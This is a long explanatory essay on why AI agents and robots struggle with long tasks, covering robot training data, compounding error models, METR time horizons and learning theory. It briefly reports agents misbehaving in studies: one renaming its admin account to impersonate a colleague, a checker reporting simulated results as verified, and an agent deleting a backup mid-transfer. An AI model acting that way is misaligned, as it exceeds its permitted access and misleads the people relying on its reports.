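If simulators can't provide reliable practice, developers need recordings of real robots handling real things. Goldberg estimates from token counts that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. FineWeb alone, a 15-trillion-token collection of web text, would take about 85,000 years to read without sleep, at three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute.

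A robot needs video paired with the motor commands that produced each movement. Developers usually collect this data by teleoperation, in which a person repeatedly steers a robot through a task such as folding a towel. According to Goldberg, the largest such collection reported by August 2025 held about one year of data, which many people and robots had collected in less than a year. At that rate, matching the amount of data used to train language models would take 100,000 years.

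The calculation shows the scale of the shortage, but it is a poor forecast. If the amount collected doubled every year, the total would pass 100,000 years' worth in the seventeenth year. The calculation also assumes that a robot needs as much data as a language model. Nobody has shown this, and a child can tie shoelaces after a few years of experience.

Goldberg's company, Ambi Robotics, had already collected 22 years of data in four years from machines that sort parcels. This is consistent with the figure of one year, because parcel sorting is a single task and a general-purpose robot needs varied data. Ambi's machines combine learning with conventional engineering, such as geometric calculations of how an arm should move. Goldberg recommends this combination in general, because robots that are useful now can collect data while they work.

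YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, including many people cooking and folding laundry. Goldberg's objection to using it as an easier source of data is that software can't recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from a flat picture.

Brooks's objection would apply even if it could, because a video doesn't record touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, roughly 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles, drops matches and takes four times as long, even though she can see and still has feeling in the rest of her hand.

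Brooks also argues from history. Machine learning succeeded with speech, pictures and text, which people had long recorded and sent to one another. Engineers already knew which parts of a sound or image a listener or viewer needs, and they used this knowledge to prepare the data. Nobody has comparable methods for recording touch and playing it back. Brooks therefore thinks that companies such as Tesla and Figure, which announced in 2025 that they would train humanoids mainly on video of people, are collecting the wrong data.

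One reader of Brooks's essay pointed out that sceptics had made the same kind of argument about language. They thought a machine could never master words without experiencing the things words refer to, but language models did so from text alone. Brooks acknowledges in the essay how surprising that was. Another reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that someone without touch can't reach into a bag and find the right object without looking.

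Lacking a sense of touch probably hurts robots more on some tasks than others. Folding a towel needs little force, and a camera can show whether the grip is good, but finding a key at the bottom of a bag depends almost entirely on feel.

### What larger collections of real practice have achieved

Holson turned the complaint about dexterity into a contest by proposing 15 household tasks for a humanoid, with bronze, silver and gold versions. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, reports how the company adapted its existing model to these tasks. The model had already trained on a broad collection of robot tasks, and most of the new ones took less than nine hours of additional data. Turning a sock inside out took about eight hours.

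Physical Intelligence's robots completed the gold task in three of the five categories, including using a key and washing a greasy pan, and the silver task in the other two. On average, they succeeded 52% of the time and got 72% of the way through a task. When the company fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model without the earlier robot training, the model never succeeded and got 9% of the way through a task on average.

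This comparison is better evidence for the data explanation than the contrast between legs and hands, because the tasks stayed the same and the earlier training changed. But it includes only two levels of training, so it doesn't show how fast performance rises as the dataset grows. Physical Intelligence concludes that Moravec's paradox is a problem of scarce data. People don't write instructions online for moving an arm while scrubbing a pan, because everyone knows how and hardly anyone could explain it.

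Two of the gold tasks failed because of the robot's gripper, which was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and couldn't peel an orange without a tool. More data would not have changed either limitation.

Google DeepMind's models show how far experience can carry over between robots. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a model in July that could make a humanoid called Apollo 2 walk across a room and put a watering can in a bin on a shelf. With a five-fingered hand, the model could tie knots and seal a ziplock bag. A smaller version, which uses techniques for transferring movements between differently built robots, typically needed fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a new two-armed robot.

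In November DeepMind released an improved model to its partners. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as more dexterous and reliable. *谷歌最强 VLA 机器人模型*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes tests on more than 200 tasks, such as tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette. Success rates rose by 30% to 100%, depending on the type of task. These are relative gains, so going from 30% to 60% would count as a 100% improvement.

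DeepMind also tried the model on working production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that Apollo 2 took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each car required. The robot succeeded 96% of the time in what DeepMind called a pilot.

Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the remaining 4% to be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. Carolina Parada, the company's head of robotics, added that developers must choose between the highest accuracy at particular jobs and the ability to do many of them.

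Ambi's machines had sorted more than 100 million parcels in 22 years of recorded operation, or about 520 an hour, and Goldberg reports that each drops a parcel a few times an hour. At three drops an hour, the failure rate would be about 0.6%. A specialised machine with years of data on one job appears to fail several times less often than a general-purpose humanoid, though parcels and car parts aren't equally hard to handle.

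Simulation is also starting to help with hands. DeepMind used its language model Gemini 4 Argon to turn camera views of real scenes into thousands of simulated practice runs, and combined these with real demonstrations. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) mentions another data source, 5,000 hours of recordings that gave different robots a shared sense of touch. That would partly answer Brooks, but it is uncertain because the other reports of the launch omit it.

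### Age, data or physics?

Robots learned to walk before they learned to use their hands, which is evidence against evolutionary age as the only cause. Walking is the older skill, yet a robot can now learn it from a few weeks of simulated practice. Erdil's version of the explanation fits this order because it also accounts for training data, but this means age alone can't predict which skill will come first.

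The data explanation accounts for more, but still not everything. Honda unveiled its walking humanoid ASIMO in 2000, long before anyone trained such robots on large amounts of simulated experience. Hwangbo and colleagues describe how engineers used to spend months tuning a walking controller by hand for each new robot or even each new movement. Robots could already walk before simulation made walking controllers better and much faster to develop.

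Both methods depended on the same physics. A legged robot is mostly a set of rigid parts pushing against firm ground, so engineers could write equations for it. They used those equations first to design controllers and later to build simulators. Walking data is therefore abundant partly because walking is easier to describe, so comparing legs with hands can't show how much each factor helped walking come first.

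Walking may also need less data. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues, 2018), a small four-legged robot called Minitaur learned to walk in the real world, without a simulator, in a modest number of trials. To isolate the effect of data, researchers would have to give legs and hands equal amounts of equally accurate practice and equally clear rewards, which isn't possible until someone can simulate fingertips as accurately as feet.

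Mistakes also show sooner in walking than in the work that agents find hard. Rudin and colleagues limited each simulated attempt to 20 seconds, and their algorithm could learn from stretches of movement as short as half a second. A robot that places a foot badly stumbles almost at once, so the training algorithm can easily identify which action to change. But an agent that writes a bad exception into a login system may cause no trouble until long after it has published the release.

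Unitree's robots therefore support only part of Patel's rebuttal. They show that an ancient skill can be easy to reproduce when practice is plentiful, realistic and scored immediately, but not that the same is true of pursuing a goal for days. Whether developers can build comparable practice for software agents is a separate question.

Hands are a somewhat closer comparison, because handling objects often involves a plan. Someone lighting a match has to open the box, pick out a match, turn it the right way round and strike it, adjusting each step to what their fingers feel. Brooks argues that robots will have to learn both the sequence and how to adjust it by touch, while current methods mostly train them to choose the next movement from current sensor readings. The robots' tasks are still short, however. In July 2026, the planning model that accompanied Gemini Robotics 2 could manage tasks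 lasting several minutes and involving hundreds of decisions.

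## What goes wrong as a task gets longer?

An agent could have every ability a long task needs and still fail, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. This differs from the evolutionary and data explanations, which both attribute the lag to an ability that agents lack.

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, its mistakes are independent of one another, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. Its chance of success is then

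P = pⁿ

| Steps the agent gets right | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Length at which success falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Solving the formula for length gives n = ln(s) / ln(p), where s is the required success rate. For s = 50% and a small error rate, n is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length of task an agent can manage.

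Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can make progress look slow. A model whose per-step accuracy improves from 99% to 99.9% gains less than one percentage point but can handle tasks ten times as long. The same arithmetic could also explain part of the contrast with writing. One clumsy sentence rarely ruins an essay, so a model can seem fluent at an error rate that would cause a software release to fail.

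But the model's assumptions are strong. Sinha and colleagues note that the AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" (autoregressive models produce text one token at a time). Language models have since written correct programs and proofs many thousands of tokens long, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

### A half-life for agents

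Real tasks don't come with an agreed number of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used the time a human would need instead, and assumed that an agent has the same risk of failing in every minute of it. The chance of success on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's 50% time horizon. Ord called this its half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work that all has to be right.

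Retrying until an agent succeeds gets expensive as tasks get longer. On a task ten half-lives long, an agent would need an average of 1,024 attempts for each success. *agent economics a botec on feasibility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues from this that lower prices can barely extend the length of task for which agents are worth using, because the cost of each success grows exponentially with the task's length, while the cost of a person grows only in proportion to it.

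Ord's formula predicts that the 80% horizon is ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and that the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any one part can fail the whole task, and that agents aren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

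Human success rates fell more slowly as tasks got longer. The professionals METR timed succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours. If their risk of failure had stayed constant over time, their success rate would have been 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%.

Hamilton (2026) therefore fitted a formula that lets the risk change during a task:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The number λ sets the overall timescale. If k is 1, the risk of failure is constant, as in Ord's model. If k is below 1, the longer an agent has gone without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Hamilton estimated k at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading agents and 0.37 for people, and suggested that people are better at correcting their errors. Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026 and dropped his assumption of a constant half-life.

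That concession may have been premature. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that curves like METR's can't establish that the risk of failure falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. Suppose the risk is constant within every task, but half of an agent's tasks are easy for it, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. On one-hour tasks, the agent succeeds 59% of the time on average. A single half-life fitted to that figure predicts 12% success on four-hour tasks, but the true average is 38%, nearly all of it from the easy tasks.

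For the kind of curve METR fits, any 80% horizon that is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon is compatible with a constant risk of failure within each task. METR's measured gap is therefore not evidence against Ord's original idea, provided that tasks have different half-lives. People's success rates decline more slowly, and Ord acknowledged in 2025 that this could have a similar cause, because METR's figures for people combine testers of different ability.

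### The same tasks tend to fail every time

In METR's runs, GPT-5 either always passed or always failed about two thirds of the tasks near its time horizon, so these tasks clearly differ in difficulty. If every run had an even chance of success, six runs of the same task would all end the same way only 3% of the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 AI models. All runs of a task ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if runs were independent and equally likely to succeed on tasks of the same length.

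An agent often fails because the task requires something it can't do, or can't do in that setting, and chance plays little part. This supports the view that agents lack particular skills, and it means that a task's length alone doesn't determine whether an agent fails.

But when the success rates of many steps multiply, modest differences in those rates can make success or failure on the whole task nearly certain. On a 100-step task, an agent that gets 99.99% of steps right succeeds 99% of the time. On another where it gets 95% right, it succeeds 0.6% of the time. Six runs of either task would nearly always all succeed or all fail, even though the agent can usually do each step of both. METR's finding is therefore consistent with errors that compound within each task, as long as the error rate isn't the same for all tasks.

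Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks that take people two to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI models. This doesn't fit well with a constant risk of failure per minute. If the risk were constant, an agent with a 90% chance of completing a two-minute task would have only a 21% chance of completing a 30-minute one.

Zhao used repeated runs to estimate whether the risk of failure rises or falls within a task. An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length would pass both of two runs of the same task a quarter of the time if those tasks were all equally hard for it, and half the time if it always passed some and always failed the rest. Under Zhao's assumptions, the actual rate shows how the risk changes during a task.

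For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the risk of failure seemed to rise as a task went on. In the newer data this result was less stable, and it disappeared when Zhao analysed tasks with measured human times separately from those with estimated times. A rising risk could also just mean that difficulty grows faster than the time a human needs. To settle this, researchers have to test agents on the same task at different lengths.

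### Testing execution alone

Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out a plan, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. Each turn supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the total. The list of words was the plan, so any mistake came from carrying it out.

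In one test, models from Qwen3 and Gemma3, two families with public weights, had to answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

The models' accuracy fell from turn to turn, and Sinha and colleagues tested two possible causes: the growing length of the conversation, and the model's own mistakes, which became part of the text it was continuing and could make further mistakes more likely. They rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

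Both length and earlier errors reduced accuracy. Accuracy had dropped by turn 100 even when every earlier answer was correct, and it dropped further as Sinha and colleagues inserted more errors into the history. Very large models were nearly perfect with a clean history, so increasing model size largely solved the length problem, at least up to 100 turns, but it didn't remove the effect of earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They attribute it to pretraining, which rewards a model for producing the most likely continuation of a text. When the text is full of mistakes, the likely continuation is another mistake. People, by contrast, usually get better at a repetitive job with practice.

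When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every previous answer in the history was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to aim for a correct result instead of a plausible continuation. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models didn't refer back to their old answers, so earlier turns had less influence on each new answer.

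Reasoning also let models do far more in one go. Sinha and colleagues looked for the largest number of words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The last column applies the simple formula to their results:

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
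| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Without any reasoning, even very large models managed about six steps at most.

The experiment shows that a model can have all the skills a long task needs and still fail at it. But it also suggests that plain execution explains less of the lag than it used to, since a model from August 2025 could carry out about 2,000 simple steps. Adding numbers is also much easier than most real work, in which each decision can change the later steps. However, Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including GAIA's web-research tasks.

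### Long chains of tool calls

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) tested how well a tool-calling agent executes a long task. The agent, running on OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, had to compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a message into a 32-character code. It had to make 196 calls in a fixed order and carry four large numbers from each round to the next, and one wrong digit anywhere would ruin the result.

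At 99% accuracy per call, the simple model predicts success 14% of the time. On one provider's servers, 34 runs produced a code, and 21 of those codes (62%) were correct. Another 71 runs produced none because they got stuck in loops, stopped early or were development runs that the researchers abandoned. Counting those as failures would lower the success rate to 20%.

The errors were systematic. Seven runs skipped the same eight of the 64 rounds, and the most common other mistake was putting the four numbers in the wrong order. An agent with faults like these can complete a hundred steps without error and then fail at a predictable place. Developers can find and fix such faults more easily than random ones.

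Success also depended on whether the software sent the model's earlier reasoning back to it at each turn. Without that reasoning, runs usually collapsed within 24 calls. Moving the same text from the reasoning channel into the ordinary conversation didn't help. Sinha and colleagues' reasoning models did well without their earlier reasoning, but in that task the conversation still contained the running total, whereas Pai and Xian's agent apparently relied on its reasoning to keep its place. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that an explicit counter didn't slip where Pai and Xian's implicit one did.

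In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) varied the length of four kinds of task for nine mostly small or old models. Success followed the pⁿ pattern in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In one task, an agent had to follow a hidden chain of links by inspecting each one. Seven of the models always succeeded with two links, but none succeeded more than a third of the time with 16. Across long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, so the risk of error rose within a task.

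Stronger models still do worse on longer chains of events. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code that simulates a three-dimensional world in which one mechanical event sets off the next. By 13 steps, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code scored about a fifth of what they had scored on short chains. GPT-6 Astra declined least when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, so the size of the decline depends partly on the harness.

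### How agents fail on realistic tasks

A long task can go wrong even when no step is difficult. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then download it and start a server. The agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

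In an analysis of 95 failed runs by teams of agents, the original error typically appeared 18% of the way through a run, and its visible effect came much later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the places as verified.

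Agents or their tools flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, an agent noticed it was looping and made a new plan, but kept the false belief that had caused the loop, so the loop came back in another form. Going back to an earlier point would have been enough to fix the error in only 35 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan or the instructions, so the agent would have repeated it.

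These figures exaggerate how badly agents recover, because most runs in which an agent noticed and fixed a mistake succeeded and so weren't in the sample. The systems were also older, and Claude did the annotation, with no human check beyond comparisons with existing labels. Some failures weren't the agents' fault. In one part of the collection, 26 of 58 runs crashed when a provider's content filter blocked a request, and in 25 of those crashes the harness then gave a final answer that no agent had written.

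*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, found similar behaviour. Agents browsing the web succeeded 40% to 50% of the time on short versions of a task, but less than 10% of the time when the same task came inside a longer history. They failed mostly because they lost track of the original goal or got stuck in loops. Over long conversations, programming agents reread files, repeated commands that had already failed and wrote redundant summaries. On TravelPlanner, a test of planning multi-day trips, GPT-4 often met individual requirements but met all of them in only 0.6% of plans, partly because it lost track of which ones it had already met.

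Agents also fail in different ways as tasks get longer. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, ran agents based on GPT-5 and Claude more than 3,100 times on web, operating-system, database and simulated robot tasks. As the number of steps grew, bad plans and forgotten constraints came to dominate the failures. In one database example, an agent deleted the backup before finishing the data transfer. But the longer tasks also contained more goals within goals, so some of the extra planning failures reflect harder planning, not just more steps.

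Bad judgment about distant consequences looks more like a missing skill than a slip. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested whether models could pick the better option at a decision point in a long task. Two GPT-5.6 models chose less accurately the later the consequences appeared. They already reasoned longest about the hardest choices, and letting them reason more changed their accuracy by −0.2 and +2.2 percentage points. More reasoning had almost eliminated self-conditioning in the adding task, so the small effect here suggests that these models lack the skill to judge such choices.

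### Memory and learning on the job

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task fills the window, the harness has to drop or summarise part of the record. If the summary omits the reason for an earlier decision, the agent may mistakenly undo that decision later.

Mittal tested this by giving models the same operations over the same number of turns but with a shortened history. Success then fell about one and a half times as steeply with length, measured in log-odds. Mittal concluded that the number of steps drives the decline, rather than the length of the text. But shortening the history also removed information the models had been using, so the experiment shows that cutting it hurts performance without ruling out that a long history does too. Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of length from that of missing information by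 keeping the history complete and correct, and their smaller models still got worse with length.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes between completing a task that takes many steps, processing a lot of text, and keeping information from one session to the next. Improving one of these abilities doesn't automatically improve the others. For example, an agent with a very large context window still has no long-term memory if every session starts from nothing.

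A programmer who has worked on a login system for a month remembers which files are fragile, whom to ask about them, and that the nightly backup uses an empty password. But a model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so anything it learns has to fit into its context or into notes that it later finds and reads. Notes work well for facts, such as the backup's password, but probably less well for skills, such as sensing which parts of a program tend to break.

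The Effective Altruism Forum post treats this as the main obstacle. Its writer thinks a much longer half-life requires a breakthrough in continual learning, the ability of models to keep learning as they work, and mentions estimates that this is five to 20 years away. But the 50% time horizon of leading models rose from minutes to about 12 hours in three years without such a breakthrough. METR's tasks are a poor test of the idea, though, because they are meant for newcomers, so an employee's advantage from having learned the job hardly shows up. None of these experiments directly tests how much that advantage matters in ordinary work.

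### What error correction changes

The simple model assumes that one mistake is fatal. Suppose instead that an agent on the right track goes wrong with probability e at each step, and an agent that has gone wrong notices and repairs the damage with probability r at each later step. Its chance of being on track after n steps is

P = r/(r + e) + e/(r + e) × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

If r is zero, this reduces to (1 − e)ⁿ, the original formula. If r is above zero, the second term shrinks towards nothing on long tasks and success levels off at r/(r + e). With an error rate of 1% per step, the results are:

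| Chance of repair at each step | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 91% | 57% | 50% |
| 10% | 94% | 91% | 91% |

An agent that repairs its mistakes can therefore keep working almost indefinitely, even if it makes many. A programmer who breaks something every hour can still finish a year-long project if the tests catch each fault by the next day. Hamilton compares this to Peto's paradox in biology. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person, but it doesn't get cancer at a thousand times the rate, probably because large, long-lived animals evolved better ways of correcting errors.

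Multiplying errors can explain why agents fail without any gap in their ability to do the individual steps. But noticing and undoing a mistake is also a skill, and agents often do it badly, so their failures are partly due to a missing skill after all. The data explanation can account for this weakness, since finished programs and documents contain few examples of recovery. The evolutionary explanation can too, if people's sense that something is going wrong comes from emotions that evolved in earlier mammals, as Sutskever suggested.

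Developers can also supply some error correction from outside the model. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between three copies of the same model. A manager keeps a written record of the task and sets the next piece of work. An executor carries it out with a fresh context. An auditor then inspects the files or the screen but can't change them, and the manager records work as complete only after the auditor has confirmed it. Later steps therefore shouldn't build on work that the executor wrongly reported as finished.

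| Test and model | Ordinary harness | With manager and auditor |
|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench (work across several programs), Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks), Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (desktop tasks), Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| 34 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.0% | 34.3% |

The model's weights were the same in both columns, so at least part of the lag on these tests came from how the agent kept track of its work. Some of the gain may come from the extra computing that managing and auditing require. On OSWorld 2.0 the agents still failed most tasks, so checking results doesn't help much when the executor can't do the work.

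The formula with repair also holds only if an agent can undo its mistakes. An agent can rewrite faulty code, but it can't recall a release that users have installed or a payment it has sent. Wang, Wen and colleagues warn that in current frameworks, restoring an agent to an earlier point can even make it send the same payment twice. When an action can't be undone, the original formula still applies, and the agent has to find its mistake before it acts.

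## Is long-horizon behaviour harder to learn in principle?

An agent that makes mistakes at every step will struggle with long tasks, however its developers trained it. Long tasks may also take more practice to learn than short ones. Some proofs by learning theorists show that a certain number of demonstrations or attempts is enough, and others show that no method could succeed with fewer. A long task can take anywhere from barely more practice than a short one to exponentially more, depending on what the learner can observe and which situations its data include.

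### What a copier loses on a long task

In imitation learning, an expert does a task many times and the system learns to predict the expert's action in each situation. Suppose the task has T steps, each bad step costs at most 1, and the system picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert met. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a result by Ross and Bagnell: the copier's total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as

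T²ε

The copier's total error grows with the square of the task's length because a longer task gives the copier more chances to make a mistake and leaves more steps for each mistake to spoil. One mistake can lead to a situation the expert never showed, where the copier has no example to follow and makes another mistake. In the login example, an expert who never wrote an exception for the backup script never demonstrates how to work around one.

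With an error rate of one in 1,000, the expected losses are:

| Steps in the task | Steps lost if each slip costs at most five | Steps lost if the copier never recovers | Ross and Bagnell's limit, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 368 | 1,000 |

As the task grows from 10 to 100 steps, the loss rises tenfold if the copier recovers from its mistakes and about 90-fold if it doesn't. Without recovery, the loss grows more slowly by 1,000 steps, but only because the copier has already lost a large share of the task.

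Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train the system on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let it attempt the task itself.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each situation it reached.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything, and repeat.

The expert now supplies corrections for the learner's own mistakes. The extra cost is then at most about uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards, and ε is the error rate in situations the learner itself gets into. This grows in proportion to T as long as u stays small. DAgger beat earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing *Super Mario Bros.*

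But if one mistake can ruin everything that follows, u is as large as T, and the error can again grow with the square of T. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without extra assumptions, no method avoids this, even one that can question the expert during training. DAgger also requires a lot of expert work on long tasks. On a month-long software project, an expert would have to understand the agent's half-finished work at thousands of points and decide what to do next at each one.

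### When length stops mattering

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that plain copying can do much better than the older result suggests. They trained the copier to give a high probability to each action the expert took, which is also how developers pretrain language models to predict text. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the copier's shortfall in reward is at most

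8R × ln(2N/δ) / n

Here n is the number of demonstrations, R is the most reward a whole task can give, N is the number of rules the copier chooses between, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The formula doesn't include the number of steps. With a million candidate rules, a 5% chance that the guarantee fails and a reward of 1 for success, about 1,400 demonstrations bring the copier within ten percentage points of the expert's success rate, whether each demonstration has ten steps or 10,000. A neural network can represent far more than a million rules, so the example shows only how the formula behaves.

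The proof counts whole attempts instead of single steps. The copier and the expert follow the same path until the first point where they would disagree. The chance that they disagree somewhere is therefore the same along either path, so demonstrations are enough to estimate it. What the copier does after its first slip doesn't affect the calculation, because it can lose at most R.

Two conditions decide whether length comes back in. The table shows how the number of demonstrations needed grows with T:

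| | One rule for all steps | A separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward is fixed, as with one pass or fail | No growth | In proportion to T |
| Each step can earn reward | In proportion to T | With T² |

A language model uses the same weights at every step, so the left column applies. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game, varying how long the task lasted. The copier's shortfall stayed the same for the walker and shrank slightly as the Atari task got longer. In text generation, it was also largely independent of length, though the pattern was less clear.

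Human experts are less consistent than the proof requires. Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth with length is unavoidable, even with a single rule, if the expert's choices are partly random and each step can earn reward. If the total reward is fixed, length still doesn't matter, but halving the shortfall can take about four times as many demonstrations instead of twice.

The proof also assumes that the copier could represent the expert's rule, given the same information. Records of real work often break this assumption because they leave out what people decide in meetings or in their heads. The copier then has to predict a change of plan without seeing the reason for it. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that copying is probably unstable in practice, and that existing theory is too coarse to explain why.

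### Learning from reward alone

RL needs no expert, but the learner has to discover good actions and work out which of them led to the reward; the second problem is called credit assignment. If an agent makes 50 decisions and the release fails, any of them could have caused the failure.

Theorists call the standard hard case a combination lock. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a version in which the learner chooses between two actions at each step. The right one moves it forward, the wrong one ends the attempt, and only the last step gives a reward. A learner that guesses at random opens a lock of T steps on average once in 2ᵀ attempts. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) describes a similar lock on which a standard algorithm learns nothing until it gets the whole sequence right by chance, because every earlier attempt earns zero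 reward.

The difficulty depends heavily on what the learner can see. For a lock of 50 steps:

| Learner | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| Guesses at random every time | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ on average |
| Sees how far it got and never repeats a wrong action | 51 at most |
| Sees nothing until the end and never repeats a sequence | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ on average |

The second learner finds one wrong action in every failed attempt, so it fails at most 50 times. The third can't do this, because it doesn't know where it went wrong. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) proves that no learner can avoid exponential growth in the number of attempts if every observation before the end looks the same. The lock has the same length in all three cases, so length can't explain the difference between 51 attempts and hundreds of trillions.

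A more general result supports the same conclusion. In 2018 Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal conjectured that the number of attempts needed must rise at least in proportion to T, even if the total reward for an attempt never exceeds 1. Wang, Du and colleagues refuted this in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) with an algorithm whose number of attempts rises only with a power of the logarithm of T. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 raises their upper limit on the number of attempts at most eightfold.

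Their algorithm stores the result each time it takes a given action in a given situation. To judge a new plan, it strings these results together into a simulated attempt, and makes a real attempt only when the simulation is too likely to run out of stored results. One real attempt can therefore help evaluate many plans.

This works only if the same situations keep coming up. Wang and colleagues assume that the learner can recognise its situation and that the number of possible situations is limited. The number of attempts in their guarantee grows with about the fifth power of the number of situations, so ten times as many situations would raise it at least 100,000-fold. A long game on a small board may satisfy these assumptions, but a software project doesn't, because its situation includes the contents of every file and an agent will hardly ever meet exactly the same situation twice. Each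 attempt at a longer task also takes longer, so the total amount of practice grows with the task's length even if the number of attempts barely does.

### Does every step need its own mark?

A learner that can generalise from similar situations doesn't need to meet the same one repeatedly, but its data must include the situations that good behaviour leads to. Theorists call this coverage and measure it by dividing how often a good agent reaches a situation by how often the recorded attempts do. If a good agent reaches a situation in 10% of its attempts and the recorded attempts reach it in 0.1%, the ratio is 100. The largest ratio across situations determines how much data the learner needs.

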